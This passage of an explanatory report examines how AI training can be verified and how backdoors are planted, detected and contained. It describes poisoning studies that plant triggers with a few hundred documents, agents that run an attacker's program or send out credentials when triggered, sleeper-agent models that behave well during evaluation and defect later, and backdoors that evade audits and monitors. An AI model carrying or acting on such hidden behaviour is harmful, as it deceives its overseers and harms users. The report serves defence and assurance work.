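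*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer timings for proving that a fine-tuning step was computed correctly. The tests covered six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On one A100 GPU, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took under four seconds.

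Those times are for one step on one training example. For the slowest model, the proof and commitments took about 13 minutes, so 1,000 such steps would take more than nine days. Real fine-tuning often uses dozens of examples per step. The proof covers a version of the calculation that uses whole numbers, whereas GPUs normally use rounded decimals.

Proving ordinary training, in which all the weights change, has been even slower. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image model. They avoid this delay by proving how well a finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot tune the model to the test.

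Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds. A device maker could use such a proof to check a supplier's claims about a secret model. The proof would be evidence that the model is fit for use, but not of how it was derived. It covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the one the supplier runs.

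### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued in June 2026 that researchers could extend such proofs to the largest training runs. They object to relying on trusted hardware because only a few companies make it, which is awkward for countries that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Their design would work as follows:

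1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and a secret description of the training procedure.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices that belong to the auditor also hash the traffic between servers, so the developer cannot invent a run that never happened.
3. The auditor picks a step and some numbers within it at random.
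4. The developer repeats that step and proves that those numbers are correct and match the published hashes.

The proof would cover the GPU's actual arithmetic, including rounding. It could also track the total computation used, which matters because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations.

Random checks reduce the work of auditing but can miss small changes. If a developer falsified 1% of the numbers in a calculation, an auditor who checked 4,605 of them would almost certainly find a false one. If the developer falsified only one number in a million, the auditor's chance of finding one would be about 0.5%. Auditors would also check only some of the steps, so, like auditors of Open-1B, they could miss a single false step.

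Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model. Most of the increase comes from making the run exactly repeatable. They base that part of the estimate on a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, where repeatability added 1.6% to 8.2% to the time. One common way of splitting larger models between GPUs would add more to the cost until somebody writes new communication software for it.

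They estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 problems that researchers have to solve first. They consider the riskiest to be proving the calculation of gradients for a model with at least a million weights, and say that failure would force them to rethink the design. They say nobody has produced such a proof, which *zkLoRA* seems to contradict unless they mean only proofs about the GPU's real arithmetic. The first version would leave out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each word, although many leading models depend on both.

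The table separates this projection from the results that researchers have measured.

| Method | Model | Extra cost | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG | Qwen3, fine-tuning | 14.3% more computation | A majority of the committee |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights, fine-tuning | 20–40% more time, plus the auditor's own run | At least one auditor |
| Verde | Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | 126% more time, and at least two runs | At least one of the companies |
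| Atlas | Two models of about 2 billion weights, fine-tuning | Under 8% more time | The chipmaker, and whoever runs the log |
| zkLoRA | Up to 13 billion weights, one fine-tuning step | About 5 to 13 minutes for one example | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion weights, full training | 2–10% (projected) | The auditor's network devices and the proof software |

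All the table's measured results for language models come from fine-tuning. Nobody in this group has verified the original training of a large commercial model.

### What a regulator or device maker could accept today

None of the methods for checking training works on a model already trained in the ordinary way, because each needs detailed logs, early hashes or special hardware from the start. The maker of the X-ray device therefore cannot use them to check the vision model it downloaded.

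The device maker could use some of these methods for its own fine-tuning. If it outsources that work, it could give the same job to two unrelated companies and require identical results. Both companies would see the patients' X-rays, which may be unacceptable. The maker could instead rent trusted hardware from a large cloud provider, which would have less reason than the model's developer to tamper with the machines. A regulator could reasonably accept either method as evidence of how the maker fine-tuned the model, as long as the maker also tested the finished device.

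For the original training, the most practical option is probably an accredited inspector with confidential access to the developer's records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to precedents in arms control. International inspectors visit nuclear facilities and chemical plants to check what countries and companies have declared, whereas the treaty banning biological weapons has no system of verification. An inspector of AI training could work like this:

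1. Before training, the developer gives the inspector hashes of the code and data, and later adds hashes of its checkpoints.
2. The inspector visits the company, confirms that the stored files match the hashes and searches the data for known problems.
3. The inspector picks training steps at random, and the developer repeats them on its own machines while the inspector watches.
4. The inspector signs a public statement that identifies the weights by their hash and lists the checks, without revealing the data.

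Such an inspection would deal with all three obstacles to repeating a run. Only the inspector sees the data, random checks limit the cost, and using the same type of hardware as the original run makes exact results practical. An inspector can also interview staff and ask about abandoned runs, which no proof covers. For older models, surviving records might at least confirm which datasets the developer bought or collected. The FDA's proposed master file would be more convincing if an inspector had compared it with such records.

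Relying on inspectors has several weaknesses. Everyone else has to trust the inspector, and an inspector paid by the developer may be reluctant to report problems. The developer also controls the machines and could rig the software that repeats the steps, so the inspector would need an independent way to calculate the hashes. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data, a search finds only what the inspector thought to look for, and random checks can miss a single false step. Developers might also refuse access, just as they might decline to submit a master file.

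Even so, an inspector's statement would be much better evidence than the developer's own signed record, because a dishonest developer would have to deceive someone who had seen its files. Such a statement seems strong enough for a product with another safeguard, such as a radiologist who reads every X-ray, but it would be too weak on its own to justify using a model in a flight-control system.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can prepare for such inspections now by contractually requiring the developer to make training exactly repeatable, keep the data and checkpoints, and deposit dated hashes of them with a third party. These steps cost little compared with a large training run, and the developer cannot convincingly add them afterwards.

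## Backdoors that a correct training record does not reveal

A model can contain a backdoor even if every hash matches and an inspector confirms that the developer trained it on exactly the data it declared. Someone may have planted harmful documents on the web before the developer collected its data. The training record would then be true and complete, and replaying the training would reproduce the backdoor. A dishonest developer can also plant a backdoor without changing the training data.

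### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a lot of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

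The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double their usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

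At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 were not. Training the largest models on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack worked. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

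Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes. A model can easily learn to produce gibberish, but it might need more examples to learn more harmful behaviour. A second backdoor made the model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text weakened it. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

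Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

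The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | Trigger is an ordinary file path | Trigger is a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary file path is more worrying because a user's own request could contain it, so the attacker would not have to send anything. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

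This attack used about half a million documents. With only 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single run. So 250 is not a good estimate of how many documents an attacker would need to make an agent do real damage.

It is also unclear whether the largest models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attacks were more successful on larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a different attack, which used public web discussions to make models favour one of two named things. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept under 15%.

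### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Poisoned documents remain in the dataset, where someone could find them, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor and leave nothing to find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company could plant a backdoor that reverses any decision after a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, and sell the secret to applicants.

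The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h. The dishonest one produces a classifier h′ and a secret key, which its holder can use to alter any input slightly and change the answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, no test that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing which classifier it has. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of test.

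| | The tester can only send inputs | The tester has all the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models, and networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the networks, the planted clique problem is |

In the first case, the altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. Nobody can construct such an input without the private key, so testing will not find one. Someone who examined the classifier's internals might notice the signature check.

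The second case is a more serious problem for anyone relying on training records. A random Fourier feature model transforms its input with fixed random numbers, then learns a simple rule from the result. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. A test that could detect the pattern would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network (the planted clique problem).

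Replaying the training with the trainer's own random numbers would produce an exact match even if the trainer had chosen those numbers to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers instead, or that several parties could generate them jointly. Drawing them from a standard generator with a published seed should also help, because the trainer could then choose the seed but not the individual numbers. These remedies suit a company that only provides computing power, since one that also designs the model could hide a backdoor elsewhere.

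The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger version covers only simple models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish such a network with the backdoor from one without it. The backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could hide a dangerous item from an image-screening system. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments with a similar backdoor in more modern networks,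 but does not give a full proof for them.

An outsider who can only poison the data is in a weaker position than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many such examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot make the trigger rule as hard to work out as a cryptographic key. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and may not have any until after an attack.

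### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to every input to disrupt the small changes that activate their backdoors. This works only if the user knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes. The researchers also considered training the model a little further, but showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive this.

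*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes a method with stronger guarantees for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x. Then for any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r rather than about x itself, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random, so a trigger hidden in x has almost no chance of activating the backdoor. The user can repeat this with several values of r and take the most common result to correct occasional mistakes.

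The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one other mathematical family. Detecting a collapsed lung is not such a task, since adding a random image to an X-ray produces a meaningless picture. It is not known whether the idea extends to tasks like this one.

### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents study

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests and behave well, but this safety training can leave a backdoor in place. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately built backdoored models to test this. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the models behaved helpfully during evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour when the context changed, for example when the prompt gave a different year. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training.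 Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, add that adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it, could hide a backdoor rather than remove it.

More specialised training has since worked better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), disturbing the model's internal activity during training improved backdoor removal even when the defenders did not know the trigger. But nobody can yet confirm that a backdoor is completely gone. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, still list this as unsolved after a multi-year research programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

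### How well detectors work in 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are public. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat some of this text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether the model responds to them unusually. These backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to activate one, which helps the scanner find them.

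AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because that sample is small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

Even a much lower false-positive rate would be a problem on a large model hub. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would find 88 backdoored models, miss 12 and flag 999 clean ones.

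The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that plain sampling from a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase, produced only one output in 512 that was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another detector, which looks for unusual changes in a fine-tuned model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones when the test included models trained with different settings. With a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

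Reese and colleagues also found that detectors' scores depend on which models they are tested on. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Four teams' detectors scored 1 on the official language-model test. On 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who needs only an occasional success might therefore prefer a less reliable backdoor. Clean models can also cause false alarms because they learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these behave much like planted triggers.

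Backdoors are harder to detect for people who can only chat with a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that feeding models' answers back to them as new prompts exposed a trigger in 2.16% of attempts and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of attempts on clean models.

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower backdoor. They fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already held certain views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations. Auditors using five standard techniques found the behaviour only when they knew which politician it favoured, and even then the most successful technique worked just 17% of the time.

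### Why failure-free use says little about a backdoor

The formula that converts failure-free hours into a limit on the failure rate assumes that failures occur at random. An attacker decides when the trigger appears. If nobody has used it yet, a backdoored model and a clean one behave the same, so

Pr(no failures | backdoor) = Pr(no failures | no backdoor)

and a long clean record does not change the odds that the model has a backdoor.

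*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that activates only when the system date is in 2026. The agent then sends the user's credentials to the attacker while completing the requested task. A company could have used such an agent for all of 2025 without seeing a problem. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that the backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and that standard alignment tests did not reveal it.

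Ordinary testing has the same limitation, because testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. A billion random guesses would have a one in 100 billion chance of including it. Fuzzy triggers improve these odds, but a tester would still need some clue about where to look.

### Reading source code, weights and training data

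A reviewer can find a backdoor in a conventional program by reading the code, without triggering the backdoor. For example, a line that sends passwords to another computer only in 2026 looks suspicious even when read in other years. A model's weights and training data do not allow this kind of review.

| | Source code | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes | No | Yes, one document at a time |
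| Where a backdoor appears | In particular instructions | In patterns across many numbers | In documents that link a trigger to a behaviour |
| Main difficulty | Disguised code, as in XZ Utils | Knowing which patterns matter | The number of documents |

Researchers can learn a lot about a backdoor from a model's weights if they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Some patterns distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and suppressing certain patterns stopped the switch. But patterns that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Reese and colleagues tried a similar approach on a question-answering model and could not isolate its backdoor.

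Training data is readable, but there is too much of it for people to read in full. If the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. A person who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would produce about 260,000 false alarms.

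Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of fine-tuning data for suspicious content. The model identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although more of its warnings were false than at higher concentrations. This method seems useful for a fine-tuning dataset of thousands of conversations. It would be much less effective if only one document in a million were poisoned, especially if the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, as many of Hu and colleagues' did.

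### Systems that stay safe if the model misbehaves

Since no check can rule out a backdoor, the maker of a critical system also has to limit the harm a bad model could do. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and independent testing before deployment. For the X-ray triage device, someone other than the model's publisher should test the finished system on new images from the hospitals that will use it. Some of these images should have implants, text labels or poor exposure, which could confuse even a model without a backdoor. The tests would provide good evidence of ordinary accuracy, but not of how the device would respond to a secret trigger.

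Restricting the inputs makes it harder for an attacker to deliver a trigger. The X-ray device could accept images only from the hospital's own scanners, remove any text and convert every image to the same size and format. This might destroy a trigger made of a few altered pixels, but it would not stop one that occurs naturally, such as a particular type of implant. An agent has the same problem if the trigger is an ordinary file path, because it cannot refuse every such path.

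A runtime monitor checks what the model does while it is in use. Hu and colleagues recommend one for agents, because a backdoor can do harm only by producing an action. An agent can run in isolation with as few permissions as possible, choose only from a list of approved commands, and ask a person before doing anything risky. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that monitoring the agent's tool calls also catches the *SilentCall* attack.

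Other monitors look for signs of a backdoor in the model's text. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small second model to predict the main model's next words, and treats unusually poor predictions as a warning. In the main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests. Short answers can cause false alarms, and the method can fail if the second model has learned the same backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 5.2% to 7.6% for a different monitor on clean models. At those rates, a service with 1,000 requests a day would get 52 to 76 false alarms.

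Such monitors are less useful when the harmful output is an ordinary wrong answer. If the X-ray model reports a healthy lung, the report alone does not show whether it is true. A second model could help. If each model independently missed 5% of collapsed lungs and the device raised an alert when either found one, the device would miss only 0.25%. In practice, models often fail on the same difficult images, and using either model's alerts also increases false alarms. To protect against backdoors, the models need different origins. Two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model could share its backdoor, and even separate publishers may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

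A simple backup gives firmer protection because it does not depend on any model being right. The X-ray device could let the model move patients forward in the queue but use a short conventional program to ensure that nobody waits more than, say, 30 minutes longer than they would have without the model. Engineers can write that limit as a requirement, trace it to the code and test it, and it holds whatever the model does. In an aircraft, a conventional program could compare a network's estimate of the runway's position with satellite navigation and ignore the estimate if the two disagree. This approach requires a safe alternative when the program overrules the model, such as abandoning the landing and trying again. It is much harder to use for a task that only the model can do and that cannot wait for a person.
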